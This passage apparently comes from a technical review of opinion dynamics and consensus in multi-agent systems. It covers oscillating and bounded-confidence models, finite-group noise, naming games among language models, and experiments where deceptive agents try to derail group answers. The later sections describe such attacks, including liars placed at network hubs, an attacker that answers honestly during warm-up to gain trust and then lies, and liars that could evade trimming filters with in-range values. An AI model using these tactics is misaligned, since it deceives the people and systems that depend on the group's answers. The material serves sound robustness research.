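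The third test was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four peers that were always wrong, and the verifier was itself a language model. With a five-round delay, the agents were right 61% of the time on one set of questions and 79% on the other, almost the same as the 60% and 78% without delay. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

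### Agents that switch forever

Groups can also oscillate without any delay. For example, two averaging agents that give all their weight to each other swap opinions forever. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao, 2019) gives the general condition. In a network where every agent can influence every other, opinions oscillate from almost every start if some whole number above one divides the length of every closed loop of influence. This happens in a star network whose members ignore their own opinions, because every loop goes out from the hub and back, so its length is even. If even one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, it creates a loop of length one, and the oscillation fades.

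This remedy can fail when agents see only one another's final answers. In *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026) study agents that hold private opinions between −1 and 1 but show others only an action, such as "yes" (1) or "no" (−1). Each agent updates its opinion to a weighted average of its own opinion, with weight α, and its neighbours' average action, with weight 1 − α.

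Suppose two agents hear only each other, α is 0.5, and an agent answers "yes" if its opinion is zero or higher. Agent 1 starts at 1/3 and agent 2 at −1/3. Agent 1 moves halfway to −1 and lands on −1/3, while agent 2 moves halfway to 1 and lands on 1/3. They have swapped opinions, and they swap again in every later round. Munif and colleagues show that such a cycle exists for every α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, the private opinions move only between 0.053 and −0.053, but both public answers flip every round.

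The cycle arises from many starting points. With α = 0.5, any two agents that begin with different answers keep swapping them, unless an opinion lies exactly at the end of the scale. Two agents that begin with the same answer keep it, so if both starting opinions are uniformly random, half of all pairs never settle.

Part of a network can nevertheless hold its answer permanently. With two possible answers and a threshold of zero, a group of agents keeps a shared answer whatever the other agents do if and only if each member gives at least half its weight to other members of the group. An outsider that gives more than half its weight to such a group eventually adopts the group's answer permanently. This protects a group with the true answer from any number of liars outside it, and a group with a false answer from correction.

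Simulations that treat all agents as average can underestimate how far an answer spreads. In a simulation with four possible answers, Munif and colleagues gave eleven agents different thresholds for changing their answer, and a cluster of four agents brought all the others to its answer. When every agent had the average thresholds instead, no agent outside the cluster adopted its answer.

### Bounded confidence

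In 2002 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published a model in which agents listen only to opinions similar to their own. In each round, every agent adopts the unweighted average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own, including its own. This distance is called the agent's confidence radius. For example, four agents at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 with a radius of 0.2 move to 0.05, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55 and stay there. If all agents have the same radius, opinions always stop changing after a finite number of rounds, though often in separate clusters, as in this example.

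When agents have different radii, one may listen to another that ignores it. For years researchers expected opinions to converge here too. Su and Yu (2016), in *Partial Convergence of Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, called the question open but wrote that convergence was "supported by vast simulation results". Anahita Mirtabatabaei and Francesco Bullo had conjectured it in 2012 and outlined a proof that began by showing that the pattern of who listens to whom eventually stops changing.

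In October 2026, Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin refuted that step with a seven-agent example in *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence*. The middle agent is at 84 and has a radius of 12. Its two nearest neighbours approach 72 and 96, exactly 12 away, but each round they jump to the other side of these values and their distance from them shrinks to one sixth. The middle agent therefore hears both of them every second round, forever. It stays at 84 because their pulls cancel, and all seven opinions converge.

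A six-agent example contradicts a theorem in the 2012 paper. According to the theorem, once who listens to whom stops changing, each agent's opinion either stops changing or approaches its final value from one side. In the example, who listens to whom never changes, but four agents' opinions keep jumping from one side of their final values to the other. Normally the slowest-fading part of the disagreement eventually dominates and makes the approach one-sided. The starting opinions in the example contain none of that part, a case the proof leaves out.

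Both examples converge, so they left the main conjecture open. A couple of weeks later, *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) refuted it with six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds. Agents 1 and 6 stay at 0 and 1 because their radius is only 0.001. Agents 2 and 3 have radii of 0.25 and 0.59, and agents 5 and 4 are their mirror images around 0.5.

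| Round | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 |

At first agent 2 hears only itself and agent 1, so its opinion halves every round. Agent 5's opinion moves toward 1, and by round 4 it is out of agent 3's range. Agent 3 then drops to about 0.25, where it comes within agent 2's range and pulls agent 2's opinion up again. By round 9 agent 5 is back within agent 3's range, so agent 3 returns to 0.4 and the cycle restarts. No agent in this group lies, makes mistakes or acts at random, although the two at the ends behave like fully stubborn agents.

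### How likely failure is from a random start

From a random start, the pattern of who listens to whom has a positive probability of never settling, because the six-agent cycle attracts nearby starts. For example, if agents 2 and 5 start slightly and symmetrically off their places in the cycle, the deviation shrinks by a factor of 1,024 every ten rounds. Hegarty and colleagues first thought that the pattern might still settle from almost every random start, because their counterexamples require certain final distances to match a radius exactly. The six-agent cycle does not require such a match. The refuted theorem about one-sided approach may still hold for almost all starts.

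In *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026) reach the same conclusion for a variant in which an agent's radius determines who hears it rather than whom it hears. Their example has 53 agents in five clusters and approaches a cycle of 55 rounds. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found this example and the counterexamples in their earlier paper.

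Nobody knows the probability of failure, which depends on how one draws the starting opinions and radii. The earlier simulations suggest it is low in the settings researchers tried, but they could not have ruled out failure. If one random start in a million never settled, there would be a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs.

When opinions have several components, the way distance is measured can also affect whether they settle. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026), in *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, place four agents with small radii at (0,0,0), (9,0,0), (0,9,0) and (0,0,9). A fifth, with a radius of 10.5, starts at (1,1,1). If distance is the sum of the differences in each component, the fifth agent hears all the others and moves to the average of all five positions, (2,2,2). There it hears only the agent at (0,0,0),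 so it moves halfway toward that agent, back to (1,1,1), and the cycle repeats. This mechanism cannot work with ordinary straight-line distance.

Similar constructions produce cycles of any length of two or more rounds. However, Proskurnikov and Zabarianska prove that groups of four or fewer agents never cycle and that groups of three or fewer always converge. It remains open whether four agents always converge, whether five can cycle when each opinion is a single number, and whether opinions can keep changing forever without repeating.

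## Finite groups and noise in simulation

Mean-field equations describe very large populations, in which the random choices of individual agents average out. In a group of a hundred agents, they average out only partly, and over a long run the remaining randomness can determine the group's final state.

In the voter model, an agent copies the opinion of a random member of the group at each update. If the share x holding opinion 1 is 20%, gains and losses balance on average, so the mean-field equation is dx/dt = 0 and predicts that the share stays at 20%. A finite group instead drifts at random until everyone agrees, after which nothing can change. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) gives the known results for this case. A group of N agents has a 20% chance of ending with everyone at opinion 1, whatever its size, and takes about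 0.5N updates per agent to agree, or 50 for 100 agents and 500 for 1,000. The mean-field equation correctly predicts the average share over many runs, but each run ends at 0% or 100%.

Chance can also remove an equilibrium. In the earlier example without slips (contagion rate 0.2, recovery rate 0.18), the mean-field equation has a stable equilibrium at 10% false. In a group of 100 agents, that is only ten false agents, and sooner or later all of them happen to recover before they mislead anyone else. No new error can arise after that. A group that starts with ten false agents takes about 110 units of time on average to reach this point. A group of 1,000 with the same initial share takes several thousand.

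If agents slip, errors keep returning and the false share fluctuates around its equilibrium. With a slip rate of 0.02, contagion of 0.2 and recovery of 0.36, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points in a group of 100 agents and 1.3 points in a group of 1,000. In the smaller group, an observed share of 14% would therefore be consistent with a predicted 10%.

### The approximation bound

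Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, bounded the probability of a large departure from the mean-field path. Let X(t) be the actual fractions in a group of N agents, x(t) the mean-field solution from the same start, and δ a tolerance. As Kara and Martins (2023) restate the result in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, for any fixed time T and large enough N,

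P(the distance between X and x reaches δ by time T) ≤ 2 exp(−cδ²N).

If c were 1, for example, the bound for a tolerance of 0.1 would be 74% for 100 agents and 0.009% for 1,000. But the required N depends on T and δ, and in general c also depends on T.

Jain and colleagues cite a bound of this kind for their April model over L time steps, where L may grow at most in proportion to N. Their printed formula has L in the exponent where N should be. This would make the approximation more reliable over longer runs, which cannot be right, because extra time only adds opportunities for a large departure. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) and *Tracking Infection Diffusion in Social Networks* (2016) give the same bound with the population size in the exponent.

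Without values for the constants, these bounds give no figure for the 100 agents in the April experiment. Kara and Martins derive a bound with explicit constants, but it grows exponentially with T. In the example with slips above, with δ = 0.1, their formula applies only to groups of hundreds of thousands of agents for one unit of time, and to groups of more than 10²⁸ for ten units. These sizes are so large because the proof allows every deviation to grow at the fastest rate the equation permits, whereas deviations near this equilibrium shrink. The formula does not apply to 100 agents, so the standard deviation of 4 points is a much better guide to their behaviour.

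No bound of this type can cover unlimited time. If any truthful agent can slip and any false agent can recover, a finite group eventually passes through every possible state, including the one in which every agent is false. Increasing N only makes a large departure less likely within a fixed T. Benaïm and Weibull therefore also bound how long a group stays near a stable equilibrium, a time that grows exponentially with N.

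A textbook chapter, *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, adds the practical condition that only a small fraction of the agents should revise at a time. Experiments in which all agents answer at once, including most of those in the November study by Jain and colleagues, do not meet this condition.

### Switching between two stable points

When the mean-field equation has two stable equilibria, a finite group can move from one to the other. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated 100 agents, of whom 20 always held opinion 0 and 20 always held opinion 1. Each of the other 60 repeatedly sampled two members of the group and adopted the majority opinion among those two and itself. If x is the share of the 60 with opinion 1, the mean-field equation is

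dx/dt = (1 − x)(0.6x + 0.2)² − x(0.8 − 0.6x)².

It has stable equilibria at x = 0.127 and x = 0.873 and an unstable one at 0.5. In the simulation, the group stayed near one stable equilibrium for a long time, then crossed to the other and later back. This is called metastability.

The long-run average of x is 0.5 by symmetry, although the group spends little time there. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that as N grows, the long-run distribution of x concentrates on the equilibria of the mean-field equation. The theorem does not cover how long the group stays at each one. A standard approximation for random walks of this kind gives an average stay of a few hundred updates per agent for a group of 100, a few thousand for a group of 200, and about 30 billion for a group of 1,000. In a ten-round experiment, even the group of 100 would probably appear to have settled permanently.

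### How much noise a majority survives

d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, studied a similar rule and proved how long a majority lasts. In each round, every agent reads the opinions of three random agents and adopts the majority among them. With probability p, noise replaces an opinion that an agent reads with the result of a coin toss.

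Let m be the majority's share minus the minority's. Noise reduces the average lead in the messages to (1 − p)m, and taking the majority of three then gives, on average,

m(t+1) = 1.5(1 − p)m − 0.5(1 − p)³m³.

A small lead grows if 1.5(1 − p) is above 1, which means p < 1/3. It then approaches the value at which the two sides are equal:

m = √[(1 − 3p)/(1 − p)³].

| Noise p | Majority's share at equilibrium |
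|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 94% |
| 0.30 | 77% |
| 0.33 | 59% |
| Above 1/3 | 50% |

d'Amore and Ziccardi prove that a finite group follows this pattern with high probability. Below the threshold, a group of n agents needs an initial lead of the order of √(n log n) agents, or about 300 in a group of 10,000. Within a number of rounds proportional to log n, the lead enters a band around its equilibrium, which can be as narrow as one likes if n is large enough. It stays there for a number of rounds that grows as a power of n. Above the threshold, the group loses its initial majority within about log n rounds, and from then on the lead is small and keeps changing sides.

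Noise of this kind has the same effect as two opposing camps of stubborn agents, each with pn/(2(1 − p)) members. The 60 ordinary and 40 stubborn agents in the previous example correspond to p = 0.4. Their majorities lasted even though this is above 1/3, because the ordinary agents counted their own current opinion as one of the three, and noise does not affect that opinion. Counting it raises the threshold to 1/2, which d'Amore and Ziccardi's simulations of the rule also suggest.

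Another rule reaches the same threshold with only one message per round. An agent that reads an opinion opposed to its own becomes undecided, and an undecided agent adopts whatever it reads next. *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions* (d'Amore, Clementi and Natale, 2020) proves that a large majority survives under this rule if noise replaces less than half of the messages with random ones. (The paper gives the threshold as 1/6 because it uses the probability that a message changes to one particular wrong message.) Hearing more agents thus does not necessarily make a group more robust to noise, and some attachment to one's current opinion can matter more.

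### Clusters that merge and split

In groups with bounded confidence, noise can produce agreement that would not otherwise occur. Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that weak noise brings all opinions in such a group within one confidence radius of each other in finite time, a state called quasi-consensus. They also proved that noise above a critical strength almost surely drives opinions apart.

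*From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) gives the critical noise strength as half the radius. Once all agents are within range of one another, they compute the same average, so noise of at most half the radius cannot put two of them more than one radius apart.

The four agents in the earlier example stopped in two pairs, at 0.05 and 0.55, with a radius of 0.2. If each update adds a random error of up to 0.1, the pairs wander and typically come within range of each other after tens of rounds. With errors of up to 0.001, this takes on the order of hundreds of thousands of rounds, so "finite time" may be longer than any experiment. The merged group also keeps wandering, because nothing ties it to a particular opinion.

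Larger shocks prevent lasting agreement. In Nyczka (2011), *A Model of Opinion Dynamics with Bounded Confidence and Noise*, a random speaker addresses several listeners at a time, and those whose opinions lie within a set radius of the speaker's move halfway toward it. Occasionally, a random agent receives a completely new opinion. With 1,600 agents and a radius of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the group alternated between one large cluster and two. A single central cluster sometimes drifted to one side, which let a small cluster on the other side grow. Two large clusters sometimes drifted close enough to merge.

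These switches occurred only near the radii at which the usual number of clusters changes. In larger groups, they were rarer and occurred over a narrower range of radii. Goddard, Gooding and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics*, point out that, strictly speaking, sharp transitions exist only in infinite populations. Physicists can often ignore this because their systems may contain 10²³ particles, but social groups more often have hundreds or thousands of members.

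### Rounding errors in simulations

Some simulations depart from theory because of rounding error. Suppose two agents at 0.6 and 0.8 have a confidence radius of 0.2. They are exactly 0.2 apart, so they should meet at 0.7. Standard floating-point arithmetic, which stores most decimal fractions only approximately, computes the distance as 0.20000000000000007. A program that compares this with 0.2 treats the agents as out of range, so they never meet.

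*Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) reports that outcomes in the Hegselmann-Krause model change in "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" ways as the confidence radius grows, so a larger radius can produce less agreement. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 analysis had suggested that the changes were smooth. Hegselmann concludes that simulations of the model should use exact fractions, which modern computers can handle.

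Rounding can also hide a failure to settle. In the seven-agent counterexample described earlier, two agents move in and out of the middle agent's range forever, but their distance from its edge shrinks to a sixth of its previous value each round. After about 20 rounds this distance is smaller than the rounding error, so an ordinary simulation can no longer reliably compute whether they are in range. Random starting opinions make exact ties unlikely at first, but later opinions could still come this close to a boundary.

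### Outbreaks on both sides of the threshold

The threshold R_err = 1 is also less sharp in a small network than in the mean-field model. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of 32 agents, 500 for each of 42 combinations of network density, susceptibility and communication rule. They counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven different agents had repeated the false claim. The table shows four of the combinations in which each link carried a fixed exposure.

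| R_err | Neighbours per agent | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 16 | 4.6% |
| 1.20 | 30 | 19.6% |
| 1.28 | 16 | 26.6% |
| 2.40 | 30 | 58.4% |

Outbreaks were uncommon at an R_err of 0.64, but they still occurred. At 1.20 the claim-free state is unstable, but four runs in five still had no outbreak, because the first few agents to hold the claim may be corrected before it spreads further. In a very large network where corrections arrive at a constant rate, a claim that starts with one agent dies out with probability 1/R_err if R_err is above one. It therefore causes an outbreak in 17% of cases at 1.20 and in 58% at 2.40, close to the simulated figures.

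R_err alone did not determine the risk either. When each sender divided a fixed total exposure among its neighbours, R_err was 1.20 at every density for the most susceptible agents, but the share of runs with outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. A single test in which an injected error disappears is therefore weak evidence that a network is stable. At an R_err of 1.20, the error would disappear in five tests in a row about a third of the time.

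### Language-model conventions in groups of different sizes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how group size affects the outcome of a naming game played by agents whose choice rules come from language models. In each encounter, two random agents each choose one of two words, and both gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and does not know that it belongs to a larger group. Neither word is correct, so the game measures which convention wins, not whether the group finds the truth.

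Calling a language model for every choice would make large groups too expensive to simulate. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers gave each model these memories, recorded the probability it assigned to each word, and ran the simulations from the stored probabilities. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words such as "her" and "his". All agents in a group used the same model.

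They also checked the shortcut against models that wrote out their answers. For one word pair and a shorter memory, the stored and observed probabilities differed significantly in 4 of 64 cases, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. In three comparisons across group sizes, simulated groups chose each word about as often as groups of live models did.

A run counted as consensus when at least 98% of the last 3N encounters matched, which still allows about 1% of agents to prefer the other word. Small groups could settle on either word, because a few early matches could fill most agents' memories with the same one. As groups grew, they settled on one particular word more often. In GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing sizes. Above a certain size, every run that reached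 consensus ended with the same word. This size ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

A single agent's preference did not reliably predict which convention a group would adopt. Groups could strengthen or reverse individual preferences, or develop a preference where individual agents had none. Llama on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test of one agent or a very small group would have predicted the wrong convention for larger groups.

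To explain the large groups, Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation for the share x_k of agents with each memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. Full agreement on a word is an equilibrium if an agent that remembers only that word always repeats it. As in the April theorem, the slip rate must be exactly zero, though a tiny rate may not affect any run.

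The researchers then linearised the equation at both agreements and calculated the largest eigenvalue. The table counts the word pairs by result.

| Model | Both agreements stable | One stable, one unstable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 6 | 3 |

In three of the four cases under "Other", one agreement had an eigenvalue that was practically zero, so linearisation could not show whether it was stable. In the fourth, Llama with "less" and "more", both agreements were unstable, and large groups kept using both words. Large Llama groups also often failed to agree on "old" or "young", and a few small Qwen groups failed to agree on "husband" or "wife".

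Both agreements were stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, yet large groups always chose the same one. Every run started from the same point, with all memories empty, and chance has little effect on the path a large group takes from there, so it always enters the same basin of attraction. In a small group, chance events early in the run can lead the group into the other basin.

The eigenvalues show how fast small departures from an agreement die out, but not which agreement a group will reach from its starting point. GPT-4o groups converged on "his", even though small departures from agreement on "her" die out faster (an eigenvalue of −0.77, compared with −0.62 for "his"). The losing word can also be stable even when the same word wins every run. If both agreements are stable, a large group that began with memories full of the losing word would keep using it.

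## Experiments with language-model groups that contain faulty agents

In the naming game, every agent gained from agreement. Other experiments add agents instructed to prevent agreement or spread a falsehood. In the simplest of these, the group's task is to agree on a number.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B agents, both small open-weight models, to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer one result to another. In every round, it reads the numbers and short arguments from the previous round, proposes a number with its own argument, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid consensus only if all honest agents then hold the same number and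 at least one of them started with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without liars reached valid consensus, although the task has a trivial solution in that case. If every agent had adopted the lowest number it saw in the first round, the whole group would have agreed in the second.

| Runs without liars | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible liars | 59.1% |
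| Qwen3-14B, instructions do not mention liars | 75.4% |
| Both models, groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Both models, groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Merely mentioning that liars might exist lowered the success rate of the 14B groups and roughly doubled the time they took to agree. In most failures, the group ran out of time.

The researchers then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each case 25 times. The first three cases satisfy the bound N ≥ 3B + 1, and the fourth just misses it. The success rate collapsed with even one liar. Again the groups mostly stalled and rarely stopped on an invalid result.

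Some of these stalls may come from the game's rules and instructions. Stopping requires votes from two-thirds of all agents, including the liars, whose instructions recommend voting to continue. With one liar, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop, but with three or four liars all eight must. A liar can therefore keep the game going without changing anyone's number. The honest agents' instructions also state in one place that all agents must propose the same number to win, and in another that only the honest ones must. An agent that followed the first statement would wait for the liar to propose the same number as the others. The share of runs that time out does not distinguish groups that disagreed to the end from groups that agreed but failed to stop.

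### Trimming the extremes

Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, with 30 runs for each number of liars. The agents see only the numbers from the previous round, without arguments, and play for a fixed number of rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents end with the same number, whatever it is. Some liars are told to push the other agents toward low numbers, and the remaining liars are told to push them toward high ones.

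With 15 honest agents, the bound allows up to seven liars. Groups succeeded less often as the number of liars rose, and they often failed with well under seven. In a second version, software applied the trimming filter, set to the true number of liars, to the list before each honest agent saw it. Nearly all runs then succeeded, even with more than seven liars. The next table shows smaller tests, with ten runs per entry, at three temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words).

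| Temperature | Trimming | No liars | 2 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | – | 100% | 90% |

Trimming clearly makes a difference, but the individual success rates without it are unreliable. With two liars, no trimming and the standard temperature of 0.5, the success rate ranged from 10% to 70% across the paper's batches. Longer games did not help when there were six or nine liars. At most one run in ten succeeded, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

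Neither result contradicts the theorem. For up to seven liars, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and prompted models need not follow one. Agreement was still possible with more than seven because these liars had to send everyone the same number, so all honest agents in a fully connected group had the same list of numbers. If they all apply the same fixed rule to this list alone, such as taking the median, they reach the same number in one round, however many liars there are.

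Liars that report extreme numbers are also the easiest to filter out. Suppose there are nine liars, four reporting numbers near 0 and five reporting numbers near 50. The filter removes the nine lowest numbers, from four liars and five honest agents, and the nine highest, from five liars and four honest agents. The six remaining numbers all come from honest agents.

Suppose instead that all nine liars say 30, with seven honest agents below 30 and eight above it. The filter removes nine numbers from each end, and the six that remain are all 30s from the liars. The honest agents would agree on a number that the liars chose, and this would count as a success in the experiment. The result still lies within the honest range, as the trimming theorem requires. Anand and Pappas point out that liars could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range, but the liars in their experiment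 did not know that the filter existed.

Trimming also helped in ten runs without liars, where removing the six lowest and six highest numbers raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. Each agent then saw only the three middle numbers, which were probably close together. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making the task simpler for the model.

In a network with some links missing, trimming made little difference. This network meets the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four liars, and with four or fewer the agents usually agreed even without trimming. With more liars, their success rate fell.

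### Filtering answers by quality

A trimming filter needs values that it can put in order, but most work that people give to language models is not numerical. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025), an early study of deception in such work, used a mixture of agents, in which three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a seventh combines the results. It found that one deceptive agent among the seven could cancel the benefit of this arrangement. On 805 general questions, the share of answers that an automated judge preferred to an older GPT-4 model's fell from 49.2% to 37.9%. In one test on hard reading questions, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%.

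In the reading test, the seventh model could not see the passage, so it could not check the others' arguments. The result has historical interest because the models date from 2024, but messages travel in only one direction, so it does not show how a group behaves when its members answer one another.

Lee and colleagues study groups whose members do respond to one another, on problems with a known solution. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, is the filter described earlier. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be correct, and in each round it discards at most F answers that score below its own. It sees the scores of the remaining answers when it writes its new answer.

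The researchers compared this with an earlier method that relies on each agent's reported confidence in its own answer. Each group of seven agents talked for six rounds, with F set to 3. In the first four tests below, four agents ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one, and one was an adversary that sent wrong answers and always reported full confidence. In the last test, four agents faced three adversaries. The table shows how the accuracy of the stronger agents changed in fully connected groups.

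| Problems | Stronger model | Reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 school competition problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 (harder competition) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

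The attack exploits the earlier method's trust in reported confidence, which Self-Anchored Consensus ignores, so false reports of confidence cannot harm it. The comparison is good evidence against trusting such reports, but a harder test would use wrong solutions that the scoring model scores highly. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary and warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

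The stronger agents' first answers are a more demanding standard, and in four of the five tests these agents ended slightly below it, so the method mostly limited the damage. The weaker agents often improved, for example from 42% to 55% on MATH-500. Six rounds take 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

Three adversaries among seven agents violate the bound N ≥ 3B + 1, but the bound concerns exact agreement on values that agents cannot check. An agent that can check a mathematical solution may recognise a correct one even if most of its neighbours are wrong. For the same reason, scoring can preserve a lone expert's answer, which a trimming filter would discard.

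### The attacker's place in the network

Abedini and colleagues tested their predictions about a liar's position with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In each group of six agents, one defended a wrong answer for ten rounds. The groups answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all honest agents end up answering correctly when there is no attacker, so it provides little information about hard questions.

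Averaged over all models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the hub of a star network, 33% when the group was fully connected, and 24% when the attacker was at a leaf of the star. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally made attacks less successful, but did not fully offset the hub's advantage.

Niu and colleagues tested how additional links between agents affect the spread of an error, using six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions with two possible answers. Each agent has a private source that gives the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers make one agent report the wrong answer, and its neighbours see this report with a stated reliability of 0.80. A neighbour that accepts the wrong answer passes it on. For 12 questions the researchers let the error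 spread until it stopped, and for the other 24 they recorded only the first step.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled at the first step | Share of other agents misled in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, and it answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Two of the six agents had a private source with a reliability below 0.80, so on average a third of the neighbours accepted the error in every network. If the model follows the stated reliabilities, the table can be calculated in advance, so Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following. It confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it does not measure how readily grok-4.3 would believe a false claim in an ordinary conversation.

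The network connecting the agents can matter much less when they all share the same bias than when the error comes from a single agent. In simulations with up to 10,000 agents, Dhayalkar found that how well connected a population was did not explain its final opinion. Populations based on four of the eight models tested adopted false claims.

### Deciding whom to trust

Agents could give a liar less weight if they knew who was reliable, so Abedini and colleagues attached a trust score to every message. In one version, each agent first answers ten warm-up questions, and its score is the square of its accuracy on them. Agents are told to base their decisions mainly on these scores. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three network positions.

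| Defence and attacker | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Scores fixed after warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Fixed scores, attacker honest during warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Scores updated later, attacker honest during warm-up | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Trust scores fixed after the warm-up questions protected every group from an attacker that always lied. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied later was far more successful than it would have been with no defence. GPT-OSS-120B went from the lowest attack success rate of the five models to the highest, probably because it followed the instruction to rely on the scores. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions removed most of this damage, but three of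 the five models were still more vulnerable than without trust scores.

In practice, agents often have to work out who is unreliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the model. The reports overlap, so the false ones eventually contradict honest ones. As the liar lied more often, route-choice accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

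In a second test, with no liar, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together showed the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Most groups of these other Claude models reached a majority for the wrong option, whereas the Qwen groups in the number game often failed to agree.

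Anthropic points out that the two tests require opposite corrections. More scepticism would protect an agent from the lying source but also make it more likely to dismiss a colleague who alone knows a decisive fact.

### How cheating spreads

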